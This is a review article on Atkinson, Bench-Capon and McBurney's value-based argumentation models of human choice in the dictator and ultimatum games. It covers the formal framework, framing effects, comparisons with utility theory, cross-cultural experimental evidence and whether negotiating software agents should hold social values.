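# Value-based argumentation as a model of human choice in the dictator and ultimatum games: the work of Katie Atkinson, Trevor Bench-Capon and Peter McBurney

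## The two games and the method of value-based argumentation

Value-based argumentation is a method from artificial intelligence research for modelling how someone decides what to do. Each argument for or against a possible action appeals to a value, a social purpose such as wealth, equality or generosity. The person's ranking of these values settles conflicts between the arguments. Between 2008 and 2018, the computer scientists who developed the method used it to model two experiments on dividing money, the dictator game and the ultimatum game. People in these experiments regularly give away money they could have kept and turn down money they are offered. Theories that assume people care only about their own gain have trouble explaining this behaviour.

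### The games and what people do in them

In the dictator game an experimenter gives one player, the dictator, a small sum, typically $5 or $10, to divide with an anonymous recipient. The dictator can hand over all, some or none of it. The recipient has no move, so "game" is a slightly misleading name for one person's decision.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a share of the money to a responder, who can accept or reject the offer. The two divide the money as proposed if the responder accepts, and otherwise both get nothing.

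The selfish-maximiser model assumes that each player cares only about getting as much money as possible for themselves. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2021), in *Value-based Argumentation*, illustrate it with John Stuart Mill's description of the person economists study, "solely as a being who desires to possess wealth". The model predicts that the dictator will keep everything. Its prediction for the ultimatum game follows by reasoning backward from the responder's choice. A responder who cares only about money prefers any positive amount to nothing, and so accepts even the smallest coin. A proposer who knows this offers the smallest coin.

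Most people do neither. In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) ran both games for real money. According to *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998), 79% of their dictators gave something when they had $10 to divide, 20% gave half, and the most common gift was $3. The proportions were about the same with $5. In *Taking games*, a meta-analysis of 39 experiments, Flage (2024) found that dictators in the ordinary dictator game left about 27.5% of the money to the recipient.

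Offers are higher in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% on average and that responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders rejected offers less often when the share or the total sum was larger. *Social preferences across different populations*, a later meta-analysis of both games, gives the same 40% average in its review of earlier work and reports that most responders reject offers of 20% or less.

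Forsythe and colleagues found significantly different outcomes in the two games when players were paid, and concluded that fairness alone cannot explain the offers. Someone who only wanted to be fair would presumably divide the money the same way whether or not the other player could refuse it. Some of the generosity in the ultimatum game therefore seems to come from caution about rejection. An earlier experiment by Bolton and Zwick, which Bolton and colleagues describe, supports this. First movers chose between an equal split and a split in their own favour. The self-interested pattern (an unequal split, then acceptance) made up 30% of the last five rounds when a rejection would cost both players their money, and 100% when it cost the first mover nothing.

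Some people do play as selfish maximisers. About a fifth of the $10 dictators in Forsythe's experiment gave nothing, as predicted. In a 1994 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues, the dictators used sealed envelopes so that the experimenter couldn't tell who had left what, and two thirds of them left nothing. Bolton and colleagues then tested the effect of being watched and found no evidence for it. They attributed the variation between studies to context, including the wording of the instructions. So a model of these games has to produce several kinds of player and allow for a framing effect, a change in people's choices when the same outcomes are presented differently.

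### The papers

Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon worked on this problem together at the University of Liverpool, using a framework for ranking arguments by value that Bench-Capon had introduced in 2002. Peter McBurney, who had helped them devise the pattern of argument the models are based on, co-wrote the 2009 and 2012 papers with them.

The series begins with a workshop paper on the dictator game, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2008), *Value-Based Arguments in the Dictator Game*. The ultimatum game followed in a conference paper, Bench-Capon, Atkinson and McBurney (2009), *Altruism and agents*. The three then treated both games at length in an article in *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, published online in 2011 and in print in 2012. In the ultimatum game, unlike the dictator game, the result of an offer depends on what the other player does. The last two papers address this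 difficulty: Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2016), *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others*, and a 2018 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

All of them use the same three-step method: draw the situation as a diagram, read arguments and objections off the diagram, and work out which arguments survive for a person with a given ranking of values.

### Drawing the situation

The diagram is a transition system with values, AATS+V for short. Its base is a structure that Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek published in 2005, the action-based alternating transition system, which has these parts:

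- a finite set of states Q, including an initial state q₀;
- a set of agents Ag, each with its own set of possible actions;
- a function ρ giving the states in which each action is possible;
- a function τ that takes a state and a joint action, meaning one action from every agent, and returns the state that results;
- a set of basic propositions Φ, and a function π giving the ones that are true in each state.

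Atkinson and Bench-Capon added a set of values V and a valuation function δ: Q × Q × V → {+, −, =}. The function δ(x, y, v) is + if moving from state x to state y promotes the value v, − if the move demotes v, and = if it leaves v unchanged.

In this definition, τ acts on joint actions, so a low offer in the ultimatum game appears in more than one transition, since the responder may accept or reject it. The proposer therefore can't determine the transition by choosing the offer alone. The function δ takes a pair of states, so it labels the change from one state to another. Going from nothing to $5 promotes a player's wealth, while going from $10 to $5 demotes it, although the player ends up with $5 either way.

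The label is only a sign, so it does not show how much a move promotes a value. The diagram also does not put equality and money on a common scale. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2016) state that their values are social and "not numeric". In their survey of the field, *The Value of Values*, Atkinson and Wyner (2013) give the French motto of liberty, equality and fraternity as an example of what they mean by values.

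### Reading off arguments and objections

Arguments follow a template called the practical reasoning scheme: in circumstances R, do action A, to reach new circumstances S, which realise goal G, which promotes value V. For example, a dictator might argue, "Neither of us has any money yet, so I should split the $10 evenly. That will leave us with $5 each, so our shares will be equal, which promotes equality."

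The scheme extends an older one by the philosopher Douglas Walton, which goes straight from a goal to an action that achieves it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2021) explain that if a critic points out another way of reaching the goal, a scheme without values gives no grounds for calling the alternative better or worse. Separating the goal (equal shares) from the reason for wanting it (the value of equality) provides those grounds and allows one goal to serve several values.

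The scheme can be stated directly in terms of the diagram. There is an argument for agent i to do an action in state x whenever some joint action containing it leads to a state y, at least one proposition changes between x and y, and δ(x, y, v) is + for some value v. A corresponding form gives arguments against actions that would demote a value. The arguments can therefore be generated mechanically. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2016) say that fairly simple queries will find them if the diagram is stored as database tables.

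Objections come from critical questions, which are standard challenges to an argument of this pattern. Atkinson's doctoral thesis of 2005 lists sixteen, and a paper of 2007 added one more. Many of them concern facts. Are the circumstances as described? Is the action possible, and will it have the stated consequences? Does the goal really promote the value? Others concern the choice itself:

- Are there alternative ways of promoting the same value?
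- Does the action have a side effect that demotes some other value?
- Does the action preclude another action that would promote some other value?

The seventeenth question is whether other people can act so that a different state results. Neither this question nor the factual questions matter in the dictator game, since the dictator knows the sum and nobody can interfere with the gift, so only the questions about choice remain. The seventeenth question matters most for a proposer in the ultimatum game, because the responder can reject the offer and leave the proposer with nothing.

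### Working out which arguments survive

This produces many conflicting arguments. Even a dictator game with only five possible splits yields thirteen arguments and thirty-two objections in the 2008 paper by Atkinson and Bench-Capon. They sort these using a value-based argumentation framework (VAF), which builds on the abstract argumentation frameworks that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Dung ignored the content of arguments and looked only at which ones attack which. In his frameworks, an attack always succeeds unless another argument defeats the attacker. Bench-Capon changed this by letting a person disregard an attack because the value behind it matters less to them.

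Formally, a VAF has five components ⟨Ar, att, V, val, P⟩: a finite set of arguments Ar, an attack relation att between them, a set of values V, a function val that assigns a value to each argument, and a set P of possible audiences.

**Attack.** Argument a attacks argument b if the pair (a, b) belongs to att. This holds regardless of who is judging.

An **audience** is whoever judges the arguments, and the method represents it as an ordering of values. In the games, the audience is the player making the decision. The term comes from the philosophers Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, who held that whether an argument is acceptable depends partly on the people it addresses.

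Argument a **defeats** argument b for an audience if a attacks b and the audience does not rank val(b) above val(a). An attack therefore succeeds even if the audience ranks the two values equally.

A **preferred extension** is a position that an audience can hold and defend, made as large as possible. A set S of arguments is conflict-free for an audience if no member of S defeats another. It is admissible if it is also able to defend itself, meaning that its members defeat every outside argument that defeats one of them. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set.

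Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney assign the value "truth" to arguments that state facts, and they require every audience to rank truth first so that nobody can dismiss an inconvenient fact by ranking it low.

Two arguments about this evening's dinner, taken from Toni's *Explaining rational decision making by arguing* (2017), illustrate the definitions. Argument a, "let's have dinner at home", promotes saving money. Argument b, "let's have dinner in a restaurant", promotes saving time. Nobody can do both, so each argument attacks the other. Dung's framework gives no way to choose between them, because {a} and {b} are both preferred extensions.

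If the audience ranks money above time, a's value ranks above b's, so b's attack on a fails and a's attack on b succeeds. Since a defeats b and nothing defeats a, {a} is the only preferred extension. If the audience ranks time above money, the only preferred extension is {b}.

| Value ordering | Does a defeat b? | Does b defeat a? | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money above time | Yes | No | {a} |
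| Time above money | No | Yes | {b} |
| Money and time level | Yes | Yes | {a} and {b} |

The arguments and the attacks are the same in every row. Two people can agree on all the facts, reason without error and still have dinner in different places. The method is meant to represent this kind of disagreement, which is how one model can account for both the dictator who keeps $10 and the dictator who gives away half.

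Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2021) state a general version of this result as a theorem. A framework has exactly one preferred extension for a given audience, and it is non-empty, provided the framework contains no cycle of attacks in which every argument has the same value. Any cycle with at least two values must include an attack by an argument with a lower-ranked value on one with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails for the audience, so removing failed attacks breaks every cycle, and a framework without cycles has a single preferred extension. The proof requires the audience to have ranked the values in question. Someone who ranks two values equally is back in the stalemate, as the last row of the table shows.

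The calculation is also fast when the ordering of values is known. Deciding whether any ordering makes a given argument acceptable is much harder in general (the problem is NP-complete), and a modeller has to do this to explain a choice somebody has already made. In these games, though, a computer can try every ordering, since five values have only 120 strict rankings.

No ranking of values can decide between two arguments that attack each other and promote the same value. If the alternative to dinner at home is dinner at a friend's house, for example, both options save money. No audience can rank money above itself, so both attacks succeed for every audience and both options survive. The framework narrows the choice to these two but gives no reason to prefer either. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2021) meet such a tie in a road safety example, where speed cameras and driver education both save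 lives. They lean towards education because it does not intrude on privacy. This is a sensible way to break the tie, but it requires a judgment that the definition of a preferred extension does not supply.

The dictator game has a tie of this kind as well. Whether the dictator gives $3 or $7 of the $10, it is an act of giving. If the pleasure of giving does not grow with the size of the gift, the value of generosity supports both splits equally, and the objections based on it defeat each other. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2008) regard this as the right result. However highly dictators rank generosity, they can choose between these two splits only by how they rank their own money against the recipient's.

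## The dictator game model and the effect of framing

The dictator in the 2008 model has 100 units of money and five ways to split them. With the dictator's share first, these are 100/0, 70/30, 50/50, 30/70 and 0/100. Atkinson and Bench-Capon took five values from existing explanations of why dictators give:

- own money, which rises and falls with the dictator's holdings;
- the other's money, which does the same for the recipient;
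- giving, the pleasure of making a gift, which the dictator promotes by any decision that increases the recipient's money;
- image, the wish not to look mean to the experimenter or to oneself, which the dictator demotes by keeping everything;
- equality, which a move promotes if it makes the distribution more equal and demotes if it makes it less equal.

### Maximised and satisficed values

The dictator maximises both money values, so more money is always better, but only satisfices giving. That value is either met or not, so a gift of 70 meets it no better than a gift of 30. Atkinson and Bench-Capon support this by citing experiments by Bolton and colleagues, in which some dictators gave a trivial amount rather than nothing. In the model, equality and image are also either met or not.

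This distinction determines which objections are possible. A dictator considering a 50/50 split can object that 70/30 would bring in more money, but can't object that 0/100 would be a bigger gift. The dictator can only make the weaker objection that it would also be a gift.

The 50/50 split has four arguments in its favour (own money, the other's money, giving and equality), more than any other split. Of the seven objections to it, four are that another split would give one player or the other more money, and three are that another split would also be a gift.

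The only argument for keeping everything is that it promotes the dictator's own money. There are four objections: it demotes equality, it demotes image, it rules out promoting giving, and it rules out promoting the other player's money. None of these objections is an argument for a different split, so no argument in the framework attacks them. The dictator can dismiss them only by ranking own money above the values they rest on.

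### From rankings to splits

A dictator who keeps everything must therefore rank own money above all four other values. A dictator who puts equality first chooses 50/50, because every other split demotes equality and no argument attacks that objection.

The 70/30 split takes more steps to derive. A dictator who ranks giving or image above own money will not keep everything. If the dictator also ranks own money above equality, the objection that 70/30 is unequal fails. The choice is then between 70/30 and 30/70, and a dictator who ranks own money above the other's money picks 70/30. Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume this last preference for everyone, which seems reasonable for strangers in a laboratory. Without it, a dictator who ranked the other's money first would give everything away. They note that almost all subjects choose one of the three remaining splits.

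However, the paper contains two rules for 50/50, and they don't agree. In working through the splits one at a time, Atkinson and Bench-Capon require equality to rank above own money, the other's money and giving. Their closing rule is looser:

1. If own money comes first, the dictator keeps everything.
2. If giving or image ranks above own money, and own money above equality, the dictator chooses 70/30.
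3. Otherwise the dictator chooses 50/50.

A dictator might rank giving first, followed by equality, their own money, the other player's money, and image, in that order. The step-by-step conditions rule out 50/50 because giving ranks above equality, and the dictator ends up at 70/30. Under the closing rule, the same dictator chooses 50/50.

The clash arises because, when giving ranks first, all four splits that involve a gift are tied, and each survives in its own preferred extension. Using the two kinds of money to choose between 70/30 and 30/70 amounts to breaking this tie with a lower value. If the dictator above breaks it with the next value down, which is equality, the closing rule is correct. This is probably the better reading, since someone who is content with any gift and then cares most about equality would presumably split the money evenly. But it needs a tie-breaking rule that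 the framework lacks.

Of the 120 strict rankings, 60 put own money above the other's money. By the closing rule these divide as follows:

- 24 lead to keeping everything (own money first, the other four values in any order);
- 16 lead to 70/30;
- 20 lead to 50/50 (equality above own money, with giving and image anywhere).

The stricter condition would move five rankings from 50/50 to 70/30.

The model does not imply that all rankings are equally common, and the 2008 paper has no evidence of how many people hold each one, so these counts are not a forecast that 40% of dictators will keep everything. In the $10 game run by Forsythe and colleagues, about a fifth did. The counts also depend on how finely the modeller divides up people's motives. If we add a sixth value, kindness, which any gift promotes just as it promotes the value of giving, the share of rankings that lead to keeping everything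 falls from 40% to a third, although nobody's behaviour has changed.

The 70/30 split is also somewhat suspect, because its match with the most common gift in Forsythe's experiment, $3 out of $10, depends on the menu of five splits. A dictator who is satisfied with any gift and then wants as much money as possible will make the smallest gift available, which in the model is 30. If the menu also contained 90/10, the same dictator would give 10, and if it allowed single units, the gift would be 1. With a finer menu, then, the model's dictators would keep everything, give a token amount or give half. Token gifts do occur, but the model would no longer explain why $3 was the most common gift.

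### A program that generates the arguments

A year later, Parreira Duarte (2009), a Liverpool undergraduate, automated this analysis with a C++ program, described in *Modelling Arguments in the Dictator Game*. The program reads the diagram, generates the arguments and objections, and computes a preferred extension for any value ordering the user enters. Parreira Duarte reports that it reproduced the arguments and objections in the 2008 paper, which supports the claim that a machine can derive them from the diagram.

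The program also found objections that Atkinson and Bench-Capon had missed. One was a further side-effect objection to keeping everything, which demotes two values. Others concerned actions that preclude promoting image. These are harder to accept, because no move in the published diagram promotes image.

The program could not resolve cycles of attack among arguments that share a value. It avoided some of these cycles by merging objections with the same meaning. Parreira Duarte's example is "70/30 is as good as 30/70 for giving" and its mirror image. These two objections produce the tie over giving, so the program bypassed the step in the 2008 derivation that most needed checking.

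Parreira Duarte tested software and had no human subjects. *Modeling Human Decision Making with Defeasible Logic Programming* (2020) describes a later project that compared a different argumentation system with people's answers. Its developers used the system to emulate responses to their own survey about the dictator game.

### Three starting points

Framing effects are a problem for any theory in which people choose by looking only at final outcomes. Under such a theory, if 70/30 is the best outcome for a dictator, it should be the best whoever holds the money at the start. A transition system with values attaches its value labels to changes of state rather than to outcomes, so changing who holds the money at the start changes the arguments, even though the five possible outcomes stay the same.

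Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare three starting positions. In (0, 0) neither player has any money, in (100, 0) the dictator holds it, and in (0, 100) the recipient holds it. The table shows how they label each move.

| Final split | From (0, 0) | From (100, 0) | From (0, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | + own money, − equality, − image | − image | + own money, − other's money, − image |
| 70/30 | + own money, + other's money, + giving, − equality | − own money, + other's money, + giving, + equality | + own money, − other's money, + equality |
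| 50/50 | + own money, + other's money, + giving, + equality | − own money, + other's money, + giving, + equality | + own money, − other's money, + equality |
| 30/70 | + own money, + other's money, + giving, − equality | − own money, + other's money, + giving, + equality | + own money, − other's money, + equality |
| 0/100 | + other's money, + giving, − equality | − own money, + other's money, + giving | no change |

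One label in the first column is questionable. It marks the move to 50/50 as a gain in equality, but two players with nothing are already equal, so by the paper's own definition the move should leave equality unchanged. Marking it as a gain is the modeller's decision. This does not affect what a dictator who puts equality first chooses, because the other four splits demote equality either way and only 50/50 remains. It does change the explanation, because the dictator now splits evenly to achieve equality rather than to avoid destroying it.

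When the dictator starts with all the money, a 70/30 split becomes a move towards equality. Atkinson and Bench-Capon expect more dictators to choose it if any move towards equality satisfies them. Keeping everything no longer has an argument in its favour, since it improves nothing, but every alternative now costs the dictator money.

The starting split (0, 100) matters most for Atkinson and Bench-Capon's case. The recipient already has all the money, so the dictator has nothing to give, and giving plays no part in the reasoning. Taking some of the money also promotes equality, which gives the dictator an unselfish reason to take it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon expect both features to make dictators less generous.

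A dictator who ranks giving first, then own money, equality, the other's money and image, gives 30 when starting from (0, 0) or (100, 0). Starting from (0, 100) with the same ranking, the dictator takes all 100, because no argument is based on giving and the choice depends on own money, the next value.

This framing effect is small. If dictators break ties with the next value down and count any move towards equality as enough, only six of the sixty rankings lead to different splits from (0, 100) and (100, 0). These six put giving first and own money second. In all of them, the recipient gets 30 if the dictator holds the money at the start, but nothing if the recipient holds it.

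Atkinson and Bench-Capon add that the frame might alter the dictator's ranking of values. A dictator who sees the recipient holding everything may find that unfair and care more about equality, while one who starts with the money may think more about giving. This is plausible, but it makes the model much harder to test, because a shift in ranking could explain a change in behaviour in either direction.

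### Bardsley's experiments and later tests

Atkinson and Bench-Capon set out to explain evidence from the economist Nicholas Bardsley, who found in *Dictator game giving: altruism or artifact?* (2008) that people's generosity could reverse when they were able to take money from their partner. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe their start (0, 100) as a simplified version of Bardsley's game, but the simplification matters a great deal.

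An experimenter can add taking to a dictator game in two ways. The first is to let the dictator give as usual but also take some of the recipient's money, which changes the set of options. For example, the dictator might be able to give up to $10 or take up to $3. The second is to give the recipient the whole sum and let the dictator take from it, which changes who starts with the money but not the possible final splits. Flage warns against confusing the two designs and places Bardsley's well-known result in the first group. Bardsley also tried the second design in a third experiment, in which the same 29 participants made decisions in both versions. Flage lists the difference between the versions as not significant.

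The start (0, 100) represents the second design, where the average effect contradicts the prediction. In Flage's meta-analysis, dictators left recipients about 35.5% of the money when the recipients held it at the start, compared with 27.5% when the dictators held it. The effect was modest (0.26 standard deviations). Of the individual studies, 14 found more generosity in the taking version, 3 found less and 16 found no significant difference.

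Framing can also move men and women in opposite directions while barely changing the overall average. Chowdhury, Jeon and Saha (2017), in *Gender Differences in the Giving and Taking Variants of the Dictator Game*, gave £10 to the dictator in the giving version and to the recipient in the taking version, and let the dictator transfer any part of it. Each version had 70 dictators, half of them women, and used the neutral word "transfer". Recipients ended up with an average of £2.07 in the giving version and £2.13 in the taking version. But men left them an average of £2.12 in the giving version and only £1.00 in the taking version, while the average for women rose from £2.01 to £3.26. The share of men who left nothing rose from 22% to 60%.

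The men's behaviour looks like the 2008 model's result when giving no longer counts as a value. The women's could reflect a greater concern for equality, since 40% of them split the money evenly in the taking version. The model can describe both groups after the fact, but it does not predict the difference between them.

The first design, with extra options, reduces giving. *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out* (Abraham and Krčál, 2026) reports a replication in which dictators received €15 and recipients €5. Some dictators could only give, up to €8, while others could also take up to €3. Of the 33 dictators who could only give, 64% gave something, compared with 42% of the 38 who could also take. The difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). An earlier experiment by Cappelen and colleagues, which Abraham and Krčál cite, found a larger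 drop, from 74% to 34%.

Both groups have the same starting point, so it can't explain this drop. A gift of €1 moves the players between the same two states whether or not taking is possible, so it promotes and demotes the same values. A dictator who ranks giving above own money should make the gift either way. The new options matter only to dictators who rank own money first, and they already gave nothing. With fixed labels and a fixed ranking, the 2008 model therefore predicts no fall in the number of givers.

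The model might account for this through image. Giving nothing may look mean when it is the least generous option, but fairly decent when the dictator could have taken €3. Abraham and Krčál found some support for this when they asked dictators what they thought recipients expected. The average answer went from a gift of about €1 to a loss of about €0.70 when taking was possible. In versions where recipients chose whether to enter the game, the share of givers fell only from 50% to 43%, although a direct test did not show that this drop was reliably smaller than the drop when recipients had no choice.

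To use this explanation, Atkinson and Bench-Capon would have to let the image label depend on the available options. Their valuation function takes only a value and a pair of states, so they would need to include the options in the description of each state. They could do this, but it would weaken their argument against utility, since a utility function could then depend on the options in the same way.

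### Can a utility function do the same?

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's argument from framing counts against utility functions that look only at final outcomes, but not against those that assign utility to changes. Suppose a dictator's utility is the change in own money plus a bonus of 40 for making a gift of any size. From (0, 0), keeping everything has a utility of 100, 70/30 has 70 + 40 = 110, and 50/50 has 50 + 40 = 90, so the dictator chooses 70/30. From (0, 100), no gift is possible, so there is no bonus and the dictator takes everything. The ranking with giving first and own money second produced the same switch.

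Atkinson and Bench-Capon acknowledge that a utility function with terms for their five values might account for the behaviour equally well, but reply that it would have to apply "to the transitions, recognising that actions can have intrinsic utility". This is a fair description of what such a function needs, but a weak objection, because the transition system with values also attaches its labels to transitions.

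Economists already had utility theories of this type. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people measure gains and losses from a reference point and give losses more weight. A dictator who starts with the money feels each unit given away as a loss, while one who starts with nothing feels each unit left behind only as a missed gain. A 2007 model by Steven Levitt and John List adds a moral cost that can depend on how the experimenter presents the choice. If taking has a higher moral cost than not giving, dictators should leave more when the recipient holds the money. As Flage explains, both theories therefore point towards more generosity in the taking version. The meta-analysis found this pattern, whereas Atkinson and Bench-Capon expected the opposite.

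Utility can also depend on the set of options. Bardsley writes in the abstract that people's evaluations of options may "depend on the composition of the choice set". Atkinson and Bench-Capon quote the abstract but stop just before that sentence. Bardsley thought the data favoured a different explanation, that dictators give because the design of the experiment suggests they should. Neither explanation requires a ranking of values, so the case for rankings depends on Atkinson and Bench-Capon's other objections to utility functions.

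## The ultimatum game model and the case for agents with social values

In their 2009 model of the ultimatum game, Bench-Capon, Atkinson and McBurney gave the responder a threshold below which an offer is insulting. The proposer doesn't know where the threshold is.

The proposer's offer moves the game from the starting state to an intermediate state, and the responder's reply moves it to a final one. Each state records how much money each player has and whether each is content. Suppose the proposer offers 10 out of 100 and the responder finds anything under 30 insulting. If the responder accepts, the proposer gets 90 and the responder gets 10, and only the proposer is content. If the responder refuses, both get nothing and the proposer is discontented, but the responder hasn't had to put up with the insult.

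The model has six values, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon restated in 2016:

- the proposer's money, which acceptance promotes and refusal demotes;
- the responder's money, which acceptance promotes;
- generosity, which the proposer promotes by giving away a reasonable amount;
- equality, which the players promote when both receive the same amount;
- the proposer's contentment, which rises when a low offer succeeds and falls when the responder refuses a low offer (the proposer should have offered more) or a good one (the responder is being unreasonable);
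- the responder's contentment, which rises on accepting a good offer and falls on accepting a low one.

The 2016 version treats an offer and its reply as a single joint action and labels the results as follows.

| Offer | If the responder accepts | If the responder refuses |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | + both players' money, + generosity, + responder's contentment, − equality | + generosity, − proposer's money |
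| Half | + both players' money, + generosity, + responder's contentment | + generosity, − proposer's money |
| 40% to just under half | + both players' money, − equality | − proposer's money |
| Less than 40% | + both players' money, + proposer's contentment, − equality, − responder's contentment | − proposer's money, − proposer's contentment |

The labels for the proposer's money treat acceptance as a gain and refusal as a loss, but no single starting point fits both. If the proposer starts with nothing, acceptance is a gain but refusal changes nothing. If the proposer starts with the whole 100, refusal is a loss, but so is the acceptance of any positive offer. The labels make sense only if the proposer compares the result with something in between, such as the sum they were hoping for, and the states don't include what the proposer hoped for.

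### The responder's choice

When the offer is insulting, the responder's main argument for accepting is that it brings in money. There are two objections: accepting demotes the responder's contentment, and it demotes equality. What the responder does depends on how these three values rank:

- If own money ranks above both contentment and equality, both objections fail and the responder accepts.
- If contentment ranks above own money, the responder refuses.
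- If equality ranks above own money, the responder refuses, even if own money ranks above contentment.

A responder who cares most about contentment and one who cares most about equality both refuse an offer of 10, but only the first accepts 45, because that offer is not insulting. The second refuses it because a split of 55 and 45 is unequal, whereas refusing leaves both players with nothing. The second also refuses 60 for the same reason. Few people seem likely to give up 45 to stop a stranger from getting 55, so the model probably needs a looser notion of equality, under which a nearly even split is good enough.

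### Why a selfish proposer might offer half

The 2009 paper considers four kinds of offer: nothing, a low offer, half, and more than half. Offering nothing is a poor choice even for a greedy proposer, because even a responder who cares only about their own money has no reason to accept.

A low offer is the most profitable for the proposer if the responder accepts it. But the seventeenth critical question, about what other people might do, leads to the objection that refusal would demote the proposer's money. This objection rests on the same value as the argument for the low offer, so the proposer can't dismiss it by ranking money highly. The proposer can answer it only by arguing that the responder will accept, and can't know this because the responder's threshold is hidden.

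An offer of half is much safer, because accepting it demotes none of the six values and so gives a responder no reason to refuse. An offer of more than half costs the proposer more and is riskier, since a responder who puts equality first would refuse it. Half is therefore the only offer that responders would accept however they rank the values, so a proposer who cares only about money and fears refusal makes the same offer as one who cares most about equality.

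This fits the finding by Forsythe and colleagues that people hand over more when the other player can refuse. It also means that an observer can infer little about the proposer's values from an offer of half. The model also makes the proposer very timid, because a 1% chance of refusal supports the same objection as a 99% chance. Real offers, however, average about 40%, which suggests that many people take some risk. Atkinson and Bench-Capon later criticised the 2009 model for relying on "unjustifiable assumptions" about other players' values, and used probabilities instead.

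### Offers in fifteen small-scale societies

If rankings of values drive behaviour in these games, people who live by different values should play differently. Bench-Capon, Atkinson and McBurney took their evidence for this from *In Search of Homo Economicus*, a 2001 study by Henrich, Boyd and other anthropologists and economists. It reported ultimatum games in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Most players were anonymous to each other, and the sum was worth a day or two's wages.

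Average offers across the societies ranged from 26% to 58%, a far wider spread than among university students.

| Society | Average offer | Most common offers | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 15% and 25% | 1 of 21 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 40% | 10 of 25 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 30% | 8 of 30 |
| Ache (Paraguay) | 51% | 50% and 40% | 0 of 51 |
| Lamelara (Indonesia) | 58% | 50% | 4 of 20 staged offers |

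The last row needs explanation. The 2001 table gives the Lamelara refusal rate as zero, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon repeat this. But *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective*, a fuller report of the same project by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, says that the Lamelara refused four of twenty offers that the experimenter had made up, including three of the eight low ones. It also revises the average Ache offer down to 48%, which leaves the Lamelara as the only group that offered more than half on average.

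Henrich and colleagues explained much of the variation by how much people gain from working with others outside the family and how much they buy and sell. Machiguenga families are almost entirely self-sufficient. The Lamelara hunt whales in canoes with crews of a dozen or more, and have to share out the catch. Together, the two factors accounted for 68% of the variation in average offers between societies, or 47% in the later analysis. The measures were rough, since the fieldworkers ranked the societies by standing in a line and swapping places until everyone agreed on the order.

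Bench-Capon, Atkinson and McBurney attribute these differences to how people order their values, an ordering they acquire in everyday life and bring to the game. On their account, the Machiguenga rank their own money high, while the Lamelara give more weight to equality and generosity. This explanation is natural, and it has some support, since a person's sex, age and wealth did little to predict offers once the researchers knew the person's society.

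However, offers also depend on what proposers expect responders to refuse. Henrich and colleagues used the refusals in each society to estimate the offer that would earn a proposer the most money. Actual offers were usually higher. The researchers then simulated a thousand versions of each estimate to see how pessimistic a proposer would have to be for the actual offers to make sense. In six societies the average offer was above the most pessimistic estimate, often only slightly (26% against 25% for the Machiguenga, and 44% against 40% for the Shona of Zimbabwe). People behaved as if they had a good idea of the highest offer that anyone might refuse, and offered a bit more.

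This is close to the frightened proposer in the 2009 model, and it weakens the inference from offers to values. A Machiguenga and a Shona proposer could both put their own money first and be equally cautious, yet make different offers because they expected different offers to be refused.

Dictator games help to separate the two explanations, because the recipient can't refuse. Three of the societies played one, and average gifts were 31% among the Orma of Kenya, 20% among the Hadza of Tanzania and 32% among the Tsimane of Bolivia. These gifts were between 60% and 86% of what each group offered in the ultimatum game, so most of the generosity in these groups remained when givers had no rejection to fear. None of the five societies in the table above played the dictator game, so we can't make the same check for them.

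Responders' choices are better evidence about values, because a responder knows exactly what the outcome of each reply will be. Machiguenga responders refused only one of ten offers of 20% or less, so most of them seem to rank money above both contentment and equality. The Hadza refused nine of twenty-one such offers.

### When people refuse more than half

The Au and Gnau are the hardest case for the model. They refused offers above half about as often as offers below half. Henrich and colleagues explain this by gift-giving customs in New Guinea. Accepting a gift there, even one you never asked for, commits you to repay it whenever the giver chooses, and a large gift puts you in a subordinate position, so people often refuse very large gifts.

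None of the six values covers the wish to avoid debt. The model can still produce the refusals, because a responder who puts equality first rejects any unequal split, even a generous one. But if the Au and Gnau generally put equality first, their proposers should have offered half. The most common offers were 30% among the Au and 40% among the Gnau, and many proposers offered more than half, so equality does not seem to be the reason for the refusals.

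Bench-Capon, Atkinson and McBurney could add a seventh value, such as independence, which a responder demotes by accepting too large a gift. Someone who ranks independence above money would then refuse 60 and accept 40. But this fix may be too easy, because if the modeller can add a value whenever people do something unexpected, the model will fit almost any result and predict very little.

The debt explanation also conflicts with the facts, because the players were anonymous and met only once, so no proposer could have called in the debt. In the framework, "accepting will put me in debt" is a claim about the consequences of an action, and a critical question would show it to be false. Every audience has to rank truth first, so the objection to accepting should fail. The Au and Gnau seem to have brought to the game the anxiety that goes with large gifts, whether or not there was any real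 debt. The model could represent this by letting an excessive offer demote the responder's contentment, which would require a second threshold at the top of the scale. Contentment would then cover both resentment at an insult and unease about a favour, and the model would explain less about why anyone refuses.

### Should software agents have social values?

Bench-Capon, Atkinson and McBurney wanted to use the model to design software agents, programs that negotiate and make decisions on someone's behalf. Designers often build such agents as selfish maximisers. In their 2009 paper, they give three reasons for giving agents social values instead.

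One argument for giving agents social values is that agents act for people. Someone who would never take every penny they could from a neighbour may not want a program to do it for them. This seems right, although the argument supports giving an agent its owner's values, which may be selfish.

Agents also deal with people, who turn down insulting offers. An agent that expects everyone to accept the smallest possible offer will lose a lot of deals. But to avoid this, it only has to understand other people's values, not share them. The proposer who fears rejection offers half without caring about equality, and a well-informed selfish agent could do the same.

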